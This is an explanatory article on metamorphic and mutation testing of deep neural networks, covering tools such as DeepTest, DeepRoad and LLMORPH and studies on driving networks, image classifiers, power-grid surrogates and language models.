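# Metamorphic and mutation testing of deep networks before release

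## Why deep networks are hard to test, and what the two methods do about it

A deep neural network is a program that uses learned numbers, called weights, in place of written rules. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers build these networks into car cameras, medical software and chatbots, and they need to find out where a network goes wrong before they release it. Metamorphic testing and mutation testing can both help. Both were developed for ordinary software, mutation testing in the 1970s and metamorphic testing in the 1990s. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the program's output changed as it should. In mutation testing, the tester plants small faults in a program and checks whether its tests detect them.

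### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a function that adds two numbers, arithmetic provides the oracle, but many programs have no such simple check. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. They note that without an automated oracle, a person has to judge the output.

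This problem is severe for deep networks. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) repeats an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if people already knew the correct answers. No formula gives the right label for a new photograph, so testers rely on human labels, which companies often buy from outside labelling firms. This is expensive, especially when the labeller needs expert knowledge.

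Testing language models takes even more work. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that their outputs depend so heavily on phrasing that gaining real confidence can take millions of test inputs. A team that builds its product on a ready-made model often has no labelled data, because it never needed any for training. And when a question has several acceptable answers, annotators may disagree about what counts as correct.

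The usual compromise is to label a limited sample, keep it out of training, and report the share of it that the network gets right. What the team would like to know is slightly different. Zhang and colleagues define a model's correctness as

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D,

where h(x) is the model's output, c(x) is the true label and D is the distribution of future inputs. Nobody has D. Held-out accuracy puts an average over the labelled test inputs in its place, and this is a fair estimate only if those inputs resemble the future ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that test data usually fail to represent future data fully.

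One reason, according to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, is that developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each category. They want the model to do well on every category and may not yet know the mix it will meet. A test set with as many level-crossing signs as stop signs measures accuracy as if the two were equally common on the road. Zhao and colleagues add that a claim of high reliability requires a large number of samples. A network that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of making no errors on a representative test set of 1,000.

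A test set can also miss failures on inputs very similar to the ones it contains. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) show a photograph of a white shark that was labelled correctly by an image classifier from the model collection of PyTorch, a popular deep learning framework. When they flipped the photograph left to right, the classifier labelled it "washbasin". A test set with only the original photograph would have missed this error.

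### Robustness and operational reliability

The shark photograph exposed a lack of robustness, which is the degree to which outputs stay correct under a stated set of input changes. Any claim of robustness has to include that set, since a network can handle changes in brightness well but flipping badly. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness as a difference, E(S) − E(δ(S)), where S is the system and δ(S) is the same system under some disturbance. A difference of zero means that the disturbance did not reduce the system's accuracy.

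Operational reliability concerns the inputs that a system will really get. The probability distribution of those inputs is its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the failure rate of a classifier in use as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the operational profile and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Operational reliability is 1 − λ, the probability of a correct output on an input drawn from the profile.

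A model can be robust but have low operational reliability, or the reverse. Dong and colleagues use the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. It is perfectly robust, because blurring, flipping or darkening an image never changes its output. But in an app that sorts pet photographs, where 95% of users' photographs show cats and 5% show dogs, its operational reliability would be 0.05. Now suppose the app uses a model that labels 99% of upright photographs correctly but only 40% of upside-down ones. Its robustness to rotation is poor, yet its operational reliability is 0.99 as long as users send only upright photographs. If one photograph in ten starts to arrive upside down, the same model's operational reliability drops to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.931.

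Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness can support a claim about reliability only if testers measure it against the true label. They also distinguish testing that finds failures for developers to fix from testing that estimates how often failures will happen. Metamorphic tests are mostly used to find failures. To estimate a failure rate from their results, a tester also needs an estimate of the operational profile.

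### Metamorphic testing

Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with the sine function. Suppose a programmer has written a routine for sin(x) and has no table of sines to check it against. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), the programmer can run the routine on both x and π − x and compare the results.

Suppose a sine routine uses the crude approximation x − x³/6. It returns 0.833 for x = 1, which looks plausible, and 0.505 for π − 1, about 2.142. Because sin(π − x) = sin x, the two outputs should be equal, so the programmer can tell that the routine is faulty without knowing the correct sine of either input. This equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule that links a stated change in the input to a stated relationship between the correct outputs. The original input, 1, is the source input, and π − 1 is the follow-up input.

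Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed metamorphic testing in a Hong Kong technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, mainly because testers usually made no further use of a test once the program had passed it. They built new tests from the passed ones, on the assumption that the program still contained errors, and noticed that this also works where no oracle exists. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of roads or cables. In a small case, the program returns a route from c to a, through d and b, with length 34. In a large network, nobody could check such an answer by hand. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34, and the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Running the program on these extra cases was enough to reveal a faulty line.

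The same reasoning applies to the shark. The source input is the photograph, the follow-up input is its mirror image, and the relation requires the same label for both. A tester who sees "white shark" and "washbasin" knows that at least one output is wrong, even without a label for the picture. Ahuja and colleagues caution that both could be wrong. The method still saves a lot of labour, because somebody has to think of the relation once, as Terragni stresses, and a computer can then apply it to any number of inputs.

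Metamorphic tests do not check correctness directly. A routine that returned exactly twice the sine would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, and the all-dogs classifier would pass every metamorphic test that requires an unchanged label. Relations for networks are also less certain than trigonometric identities. Mirroring an image preserves the correct label for a shark, but not for a letter b, which becomes a d.

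### Mutation testing

Mutation testing starts from doubt about the tests. Here is a short program that sets a bus fare, with a lower price from the age of 65:

```
def fare(age):
    if age >= 65:
        return 2
    return 4
```

Suppose its test set has two cases: age 30 should give 4, and age 70 should give 2. The program passes both. A mutation tool copies the program and changes one comparison, turning `>=` into `>`. The altered copy is called a mutant, and the rule behind the change (replace one comparison with another) is called a mutation operator. The mutant also returns 4 for age 30 and 2 for age 70, so it survives, which shows the programmer that the test set doesn't check the boundary. Adding a test for age 65 kills the mutant, because the original returns 2 and the mutant returns 4.

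*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the general procedure. The tester runs the original program on all the tests, keeps only the tests it passes, and runs every mutant on those. A mutant is killed if its result differs from the original's on at least one test. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants. If the tool also changes `>=` into `<`, `==` and `!=`, the bus fare program has four mutants. The two original tests kill three of them, giving a score of 0.75, and adding the test for age 65 raises the score to 1.

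Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If ages are whole numbers, `age > 64` means the same as `age >= 65`, so no test can kill that mutant. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) therefore defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. In practice, counting the non-equivalent mutants takes some guesswork, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

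Real programs can have worse faults than the small ones planted in mutation testing, such as a mistyped comparison. Using planted faults as a guide to real ones therefore relies on two assumptions, which go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so a few small edits would correct a faulty program. The coupling effect is that tests that uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones.

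The same three researchers and a colleague later tried to prove some of this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980). They consider the family of programs "close" to the one under test, and within it a much smaller set of simple mutants. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, the family includes a correct program. If the coupling effect holds, test data that kill all the simple mutants will also distinguish the original from every other program in the family that behaves differently.

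They proved this for decision tables, which are simple programs that map yes-or-no conditions to actions, provided that no two rules in a table lead to the same actions. Without that restriction, the result can fail. They give an example in which eight test inputs kill every mutant of one table but don't distinguish it from another table that treats a ninth input differently.

Whether the coupling effect holds for everyday programming languages is an empirical question. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) calls the effect a foundational assumption and argues that mutants are worth targeting only if they are coupled to real faults. Panichella and Liem cite earlier studies that found mutants to be valid substitutes for real faults in ordinary code.

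### What each method examines

Metamorphic testing looks for faults in the model, while mutation testing measures the quality of the test set. The washbasin example showed a fault in the classifier. The surviving bus fare mutant showed that the test ages were poorly chosen, even though the fare program was correct. Similarly, a high mutation score doesn't show that a network is good, because a poor network can have an excellent test set. Mutation testing also still requires labels. Ma and colleagues count only the test inputs that the original network classifies correctly, and identifying those inputs requires knowing the right answers.

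The two methods can be combined by planting faults to test how well metamorphic relations detect them. Zhang and colleagues report one such trial on image classifiers, in which the relations found 71% of the planted bugs. Researchers later also applied mutation to the model itself, slightly damaging a trained network and checking which of its predictions change.

### How a trained network breaks the classical picture

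A programmer typed the `>=` in the bus fare program and could have typed it wrongly. A network's behaviour comes instead from its training data and training program, which Ma and colleagues treat as the two main sources of defects. To make a mutant, a tester can change either one and train again, or change the weights of a finished network directly.

Panichella and Liem question whether all of these techniques count as mutation testing. In their analogy, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is its program, and the training data are the tests the program must pass. Falsifying a few training labels therefore changes the tests instead of the program, the reverse of what mutation testing does. Altering a trained network directly fits the classical scheme better, but it may not resemble any mistake that happens in practice, since training frameworks don't duplicate a layer partway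 through training.

"Nearly correct" also has little meaning for a network. An ordinary program should pass all its tests, but developers avoid fitting a network perfectly to its training data, because a perfect fit suggests that it has memorised the examples. Even a perfect score on held-out data would not guarantee the behaviour people want.

Training also usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same code on the same data can produce networks with different weights and outputs. A single changed output proved that the new operator mattered in the bus fare program, but a retrained network's output can change even without a fault. To tell a planted fault from ordinary variation, a tester has to train several networks with the fault and several without it, and compare the two groups.

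## How a metamorphic test of a deep network works

A metamorphic relation for a network has the same logical form as the sine identity. If two inputs stand in one stated relationship, their correct outputs must stand in another:

if R_in(x, x′), then R_out(c(x), c(x′)).

Here x is the source input, x′ is the follow-up input, and c gives the correct output. For the shark photograph, R_in means "x′ is the mirror image of x" and R_out means "the labels are equal". The tester doesn't know c, so they check R_out on the network's outputs, h(x) and h(x′).

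Most relations for networks fit a narrower form, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, write as an equation:

p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)).

The function p is the program, f_I changes the input, and f_O changes the output to match. For sin(−x) = −sin(x), both f_I and f_O flip the sign. For sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), f_I adds 2π and f_O leaves the output unchanged.

The tester chooses source inputs, typically from an existing test set. A short script transforms each one, runs the network on both versions, applies f_O to the source output, and compares the result with the follow-up output. Each mismatch is a violation. If mirroring 1,000 photographs changes the label of 37, the violation rate is 3.7%.

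The tester can check labels for an exact match but also has to set a tolerance for steering angles, because two runs on slightly different images will rarely give exactly the same angle. The choice of tolerance can change the number of reported violations by a factor of ten or more.

### What the output should do

Many relations require the output to stay the same. Fog on a road should leave the steering angle alone.

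Other relations require the output to change in a specific way when the input changes. For example, a pedestrian detector draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. If the tester shifts the photograph 20 pixels to the right, each box should also move 20 pixels to the right.

Sometimes the tester knows only the direction in which the output should change. If a grey rectangle hides the mouse in a photograph, a classifier should either change its label or assign it lower confidence. The tester doesn't know how much lower, so the relation is an inequality.

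A classifier that labels every image "dog" passes every same-output relation, but the other two kinds of relation can catch a model that ignores its input. A detector that always draws the same box fails the shift test, and the all-dogs classifier fails if hiding the dog changes neither its label nor its certainty. Testers of language models use the same kinds of relation, but might paraphrase a sentence instead of mirroring a photograph.

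### DeepTest

An early example is DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built to test networks that steer cars. They tried it on three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

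DeepTest makes its follow-up images with nine transformations. Adding a constant to every pixel changes the brightness, and multiplying every pixel by a constant changes the contrast. Shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the image imitate a camera at a different angle or objects that have moved. The other three are blurring, fog and rain, with the fog and rain imitated by layers of Photoshop filters. Most of the simple transformations come in ten strengths, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees.

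The obvious relation is that the angle should not change at all. But a road scene has no single correct steering angle, and a car can safely tolerate small variations, so this rule would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore tied the tolerance to the errors that the network already makes on the original images. They first compute its mean squared error,

MSE_orig = (1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)²,

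where θ̂ᵢ is the human label for image i and θₒᵢ is the network's angle for it. A follow-up image with predicted angle θₜᵢ passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

The tester chooses λ. A small λ gives more false alarms and a large one misses more errors.

Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. With λ = 5, the rule permits a squared deviation of up to 0.30, which is a deviation of about 0.55 on the rescaled range, or nearly 14 degrees. Epoch was less accurate, with an error of 0.10, so the same λ permits a deviation of almost 18 degrees. Because the rule permits larger deviations in less accurate networks, violation counts are hard to compare between networks.

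The formula also contains the human label, so DeepTest needs labels for the source images, but not for the changed copies. It compares the follow-up output with the source image's label and never directly with the source output.

Some transformations are too strong for the label to carry over. After a rotation of 30 degrees, nobody can say what the right steering angle is without looking at the picture. DeepTest filters these out by keeping a transformation, at a given strength, only if

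|MSE_trans − MSE_orig| ≤ ε,

where MSE_trans is the network's error over all the images changed in that way. The weakness of this filter is that it judges the transformation by the behaviour of the network under test. If a modest increase in brightness ruined a network's steering on every image, the filter would discard that transformation as unsuitable, and the worst fault would go unreported. DeepTest does not apply the filter to fog and rain, which should never change the angle, or to images that combine several transformations.

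DeepTest chooses those combinations using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. A neuron counts as active if its scaled output exceeds 0.2. The search starts from a source image, applies two randomly chosen transformations, and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image did. It gives priority to transformations that have already succeeded, and it stops transforming an image after a set number of failures. From 100 source images, this search produced 254 images that together activated 88% of the neurons in Chauffeur's image-processing part. Applying every simple transformation at every strength to the same 100 images produced 7,000 images that together activated only 75%.

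It is unclear whether covering more neurons finds more faults. Tian and colleagues argue that it does by showing that coverage varies with the steering angle, but the rank correlation between the two was strong only for Epoch, at 0.78. It was −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo.

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. These are the totals for all three networks, with ε = 0.03 for the simple transformations:

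| λ | Simple | Fog | Rain | Guided combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

There were 6,339 reported errors at λ = 5, of which 4,112 came from Rambo on foggy images. Chauffeur made most of the errors on rainy images. The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. They also retrained Epoch with two-thirds of the foggy and rainy images added to its training data. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

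### DeepRoad and learned weather

DeepTest's simulated weather was not very realistic. The *DeepRoad* paper describes DeepTest's fog as a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain as a group of lines drawn over the scene. When a network fails on such an image, the cause may be the unrealistic image rather than a defect in the network. Simple filters also cannot produce snow, because snow looks different on the road and on the trees beside it.

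Zhang and colleagues replaced the filters with UNIT, a neural network that learns to translate pictures from one setting to another. UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. Both encoders compress pictures into the same internal code, which ideally describes the scene without its weather. To turn a sunny road into a snowy one, UNIT encodes the picture with the sunny encoder and rebuilds it with the snowy generator. During training, another network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic pictures.

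UNIT does not need photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. The researchers trained it on sunny frames from Udacity's driving data and on 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 frames of hard rain from two YouTube videos. They removed frames that showed the windscreen wipers.

DeepRoad's comparison is also simpler than DeepTest's. It counts a violation whenever the angles for the sunny frame and its translated copy differ by more than a fixed bound, without using a human label. In rain, with a bound of 10 degrees, it found 5,279 violations for the network Autumn, 710 for Chauffeur and 656 for Rwightman. With a bound of 40 degrees, Autumn still had 5,279, while Chauffeur had 71 and Rwightman had none. The three networks ranked in the same order in snow.

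Rwightman, the most consistent of the three networks in bad weather, had ranked below both Autumn and Chauffeur in Udacity's competition. Accuracy on the sunny data would not have revealed this consistency. Oddly, Autumn's count doesn't fall at all as the bound rises. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn suffers from having no memory of earlier frames. Autumn also takes the apparent motion between frames as input, and a translator that repaints the frames could disturb that motion in ways that real rain would not. The team judged the realism of the images by eye, which would not show whether this had happened.

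### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can give the same label after a transformation and still be faulty. One animal classifier labelled any picture with a bright background "wolf". It would pass a brightness test on most pictures of wolves but fail on a wolf in a dark forest. Two groups of researchers have designed metamorphic relations to detect this kind of fault.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, compare the parts of the image that led to each prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a hummingbird hovering near a flower, using the bird's head and body. When they rotate the photograph, the classifier still labels it "hummingbird", but it now uses the flower, whose outline resembles that of a hovering bird.

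To find the regions behind a prediction, they use a tool called DeepLIFT, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's score for the label. They keep the pixels with high contributions, join neighbouring ones into regions and drop isolated specks. They do this for the source and follow-up images, undo any rotation or shift, and measure the overlap as

IoU = (area in both sets of regions) / (area in either set).

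A value of 1 means that both predictions used the same regions, and 0 means that they had none in common.

To check the method, they blanked out everything except the chosen regions, and the networks' predictions stayed the same about 96% of the time. When they blanked out the regions instead, the prediction changed in every case on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also asked 15 doctoral students to compare regions from 2,500 pairs of images. When the overlap was below 0.2, nearly all the students agreed that the regions were different.

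With that threshold, the test flagged far more images than ordinary metamorphic testing. Only about 1.5% of the changed images led to a wrong label, but 20–30% of those that kept their label had an overlap below 0.2. Extracting the regions makes the test about four times slower.

A change of region need not be a fault. A classifier might recognise an ambulance by its siren in one picture and by the cross on its side in a brighter copy, and both are good evidence. Yuan and colleagues reply that other systems, such as object trackers, reuse a classifier's internal features, so losing a region can matter there even when the label stays the same. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments measure how often the regions change, not how often the change later causes a failure.

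Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, avoid the need to estimate contributions by editing the image directly. They use two relations:

- If the tester removes the object, the label should change, or the network should become less certain.
- If the tester keeps the object and removes everything else, the label should stay the same.

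The earlier mouse example illustrated the removal relation. Certainty here means the difference between the probability of the chosen label and that of the next most probable label. ImageNet comes with a rectangle marking the object in each picture, so a script can fill either the rectangle or its surroundings with a plain colour. The script tries black, grey and white, and reports a violation only if at least two of them produce one. The test covers only images that the network originally labels correctly.

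On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, three classifiers broke the removal relation 1,392 times and the keep-the-object relation 15,198 times. In one case, a network still labeled the image "goldfinch" after a plain rectangle had covered the bird.

Two graduate students checked samples of these violations by hand. For the keep-the-object relation, 96.4% were genuine, meaning that the edited image still showed the object. For the removal relation, only 64.1% were genuine, mostly because the picture contained several objects of the same kind and the rectangle covered just one. This check assessed how well the script edited the images, so it does not rule out that a network changed its label because an object on a plain black background was unlike anything in its training data.

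The classifiers also ranked in opposite orders on the two relations. NASNetLarge, the most accurate, broke the keep-the-object relation on about 9% of its correct predictions, against 19% for MobileNet, the least accurate. But it broke the removal relation on 2.0%, against 0.6% for MobileNet. The share of badly edited images was similar for both, so badly drawn rectangles don't explain the difference. A tester who used only one relation would have drawn a wrong or incomplete conclusion about which network depends less on backgrounds.

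### Choosing source inputs and relations

Running a large network costs money, and somebody may have to inspect the violations, so testers have to choose their source inputs.

The simplest way to choose source inputs is to draw them at random from the test set. Proportional sampling improves on this by dividing the inputs into groups, such as day and night scenes, and drawing from each group in proportion to its size. Suppose 90% of the images show daytime and never cause a violation, while 10% show night and cause one 20% of the time. The overall violation rate is 2%, so fifty random images have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of including at least one violation. A proportional sample of fifty has exactly 45 day images and 5 night images, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

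However the inputs are grouped, a proportional sample is no more likely than a random sample of the same size to miss every violation. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the inputs and has violation rate vᵢ, a proportional sample of n inputs misses every violation with probability Π(1 − vᵢ)^(n·wᵢ), assuming each n·wᵢ is a whole number. Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most (1 − Σwᵢvᵢ)ⁿ, the probability for a random sample.

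The gain is small. A tester who already suspects the night scenes can do much better by taking 25 images from each group, which raises the chance of finding a violation to 99.6%. But the expected violation rate in that sample is 10%, five times the true rate, so the tester would have to reweight the groups before reporting a rate, which isn't necessary with a proportional sample.

The number of source inputs matters more than the number of follow-up inputs. Ten altered copies of one photograph are likely to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than ten different photographs.

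A tester can also combine relations, for example by rotating an image, then blurring it, then raising the contrast, and requiring the label to stay the same. Even a short list of transformations yields far too many such chains to try them all. *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to find a small set of good chains. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate sets, scores them on a sample of images, and recombines and alters the better ones over many generations. The search favors sets that are small, provoke many errors and exercise much of the network. Because these goals conflict, it returns several sets, none of which is beaten by another on every goal, and the tester picks one.

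DeepTest searches for a good combination of transformations for each image, whereas HOMRS searches for combinations that work across the whole dataset, so a tester can reuse them on new images without searching again. On two digit-recognition networks, HOMRS's combinations caused more errors and covered more neurons than random ones.

Chaining is risky because several harmless changes can add up to one that makes a digit unreadable. To guard against this, HOMRS runs the network several times with random neurons switched off, and treats a combination of changes as unsuitable if the averaged predictions become too uncertain. As with DeepTest's filter, the drawback is that this check may hide a weakness in the network, because the network may be uncertain about a digit that is perfectly readable.

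### Power grids, where physics supplies the relations

Deciding whether fog should change a steering angle takes judgement, but for some networks mathematics determines how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost within electrical limits. Conventional solvers are slow, so researchers train networks to predict the solution. Renumbering the grid's connection points, called buses, doesn't change the grid, so the predictions should stay the same apart from the numbering.

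Peng and Nair (November 2026) define 13 such relations in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*. Eight change only the description of the grid, for instance by reordering the rows of a table or swapping the two ends of a power line. The other five change the grid's components but preserve the electrical problem, for instance by splitting a customer's load into two halves at the same bus.

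Each relation comes with an output map that undoes the change before the comparison. If the new file lists old buses 3, 1 and 2 in that order, the map puts the predicted voltages back in the order 1, 2, 3. For a split generator it adds up the two halves. Writing T for the transformation, P for the output map and d for the grid data, they measure the discrepancy as

Δ = max over c of MAE_c(P h(Td), h(d)) / τ_c.

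The index c runs over four kinds of output (voltage size, voltage angle, and two kinds of generator power), MAE is the mean absolute difference, and τ is a threshold of 10⁻⁶ in the units of each output. A value above 1 is a violation.

They tested 17 configurations. Two were publicly downloadable trained networks, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M. The other 15 had random weights, to show whether a design guarantees a relation before any training. Every configuration broke at least six of the 13 relations, and at least four even when the threshold was a thousand times looser.

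Training did not help the networks satisfy the relations much. Peng and Nair compared each trained network with untrained copies of itself on five grids, and both versions passed and failed the same relations overall. The trained network usually had the larger discrepancies, partly because an untrained network's outputs hardly vary. For GridSFM, merely reordering table rows changed the cost implied by its predictions by a median of 23.4%.

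In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, a companion study from the same month, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) address two objections to such results. The first is that the test itself might contain a mistake. To check, they solve both the original and the transformed grid with a conventional solver and admit the pair only if the two costs agree to within one part in a billion and the solutions satisfy the physical constraints. Of 6,385 pairs, 6,370 passed.

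The researchers then checked whether the differences could be rounding errors, since computers round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order. They repeated the tests with more digits of precision on 53 borderline combinations of model and relation. In 36 of them the discrepancy shrank to almost nothing, which showed that rounding had caused it. In the other 17 it barely changed. The threshold of 10⁻⁶ had separated the two groups correctly in all 53 cases.

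After these checks, 504 of 831 test cells still failed. Each cell is one model tested on one grid under one relation in one round. On a standard 14-bus grid, renumbering changed one of GridSFM's predictions of reactive power, which supports the voltage, by 0.30 units. That is about 30,000 times the threshold for a single value. This grid is smaller than GridSFM was designed for, but the same relation also failed on grids within its intended range.

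Even an exact relation leaves some doubt about what a violation means, because a grid can have more than one optimal solution. The network might give one of them before the renumbering and another after it. Nair and colleagues work out how much error a discrepancy implies. Let δ be the distance between the two predictions, let e₁ and e₂ be their distances from the nearest optimal solutions, and let D be the greatest distance between any two optimal solutions. Going from one prediction to the other by way of those solutions gives

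δ ≤ e₁ + D + e₂,

so at least one prediction is off by (δ − D)/2 or more. If there is only one optimum, D is 0 and the error is at least half the discrepancy. The researchers could only estimate D, by starting a solver from 27 different points. In 100 of 106 failing cells for the two downloadable networks, the discrepancy was more than 100 times the spread of solutions they found.

Checking the predictions against the physical equations would have been simpler and would also have shown that these networks were faulty. None of the predictions examined satisfied the equations, and each left at least one bus out of balance by more than 0.51 units. The relations were more useful for finding the cause. The researchers replaced GridSFM's internal values step by step and traced the renumbering failure to a feature that gave each power line a plus or minus sign according to its bus numbers. In the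 14-bus example, renumbering had flipped 13 of the 25 signs. Correcting the feature reduced the largest discrepancy from 0.296 to less than a millionth.

They identified five faults of this kind in the two networks, then put them back one at a time to see which relations detected them. Three relations were enough to detect all five: renumbering buses, reordering rows, and reversing power lines. This suggests that a small, well-chosen set of relations can catch many of the faults that a large one would, though the researchers had originally found the faults with these same relations. The corrected GridSFM passed the renumbering and reordering tests on all four grids where they tried it, but they could show on only one of them that its accuracy had fallen by no more than 10%.

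Using relations as training data gave mixed results too. Peng and Nair retrained four networks with transformed grids mixed in. Error on transformed grids fell for three and rose by 3.2% for the fourth. The largest improvement, 87%, came mostly from a mismatch between the software used in training and in testing, which had made the original network look worse than it was.

The same approach works for other optimisation problems. Nair and colleagues tested POMO, a network that plans the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Rotating or reflecting the map should not change the length of the planned trip, but the length changed in 12.7% of cases with 20 cities and 89.5% with 100 cities. Yet POMO's trips through 100 cities were on average only 0.348% longer than the shortest possible ones.

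## Metamorphic tests of language models, agents and robots

Metamorphic tests are harder to apply to text than to power grids. Renumbering the parts of a grid leaves the correct output exactly the same, and a computer can compare the two predictions by subtracting one from the other. Two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing, though, and two good answers to a question may have almost no words in common. A language model may also answer the same question differently when asked again.

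### Free text as input and output

The most obvious transformation for text is a paraphrase. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding how a hypothesis sentence relates to a premise sentence. The answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" otherwise. The metamorphic relation requires the same answer for an input and its paraphrase.

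In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence about a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral" for the source input and "entailment" for the paraphrase. A script can detect this violation just by comparing the two answers. A person reviewing the case can see that "neutral" was right, since the man might have been playing at home. The task instructions were identical in both runs, so they can't have caused the change.

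The testing tool LLMORPH uses ordinary code for mechanical changes, such as adding spaces or swapping letters, and a language model for subtler ones, such as paraphrases. This takes little work, but the model that writes the tests can make mistakes too.

Comparing outputs is easy in natural language inference because there are only three possible answers. For answers in free text, LLMORPH measures semantic similarity. A small neural network turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

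sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

LLMORPH counts two answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. Cho and colleagues inspected trial outputs and chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine violations, accepting the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) shows the whole process on a question about glaciers. The model under test, GPT-4o, received a passage saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It had to name geological features formed by glaciers, using only the passage, or answer "unknown". It answered "unknown" to the original input and "cirque" after the tool added random spaces. The researchers count "unknown" as correct. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't mention this, so the answer "cirque" is true but breaks the instruction to use only the passage.

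Random variation makes violations harder to interpret. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that software and hardware details can make outputs vary even when the model always picks the most probable piece. An answer that changes after a paraphrase may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the paraphrase.

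### A large trial on three language models

To find out how well such tests work, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks. The 44 papers contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks. Most of the relations require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires outputs that differ.

The researchers implemented 36 of the relations, 15 with ordinary code and 21 using the language model Hermes 2. They applied these relations to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, rating how positive a text is (sentiment analysis), and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text (relation extraction). For each task they drew 1,000 inputs at random from a labelled dataset. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which therefore answered some questions it had reworded. They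 report 561,267 tests, but their results tables add up to 549,548.

The average violation rate was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. The task made a larger difference: the rate was 12% for question answering, 17% for inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for relation extraction. The choice of relation mattered most, with rates from 0% to 80%. Here are some examples:

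| Change to the input | Required output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equivalent | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Equivalent | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Equivalent | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent | 17% |
| Misspelled word | Equivalent | 20% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | 80% |

The top row is the baseline, where sending the same text twice broke the relation 10% of the time, so much of the 17% violation rate for paraphrases may be random variation. The comparison is rough because a larger share of the unchanged inputs came from sentiment and relation extraction, the two tasks with the most violations.

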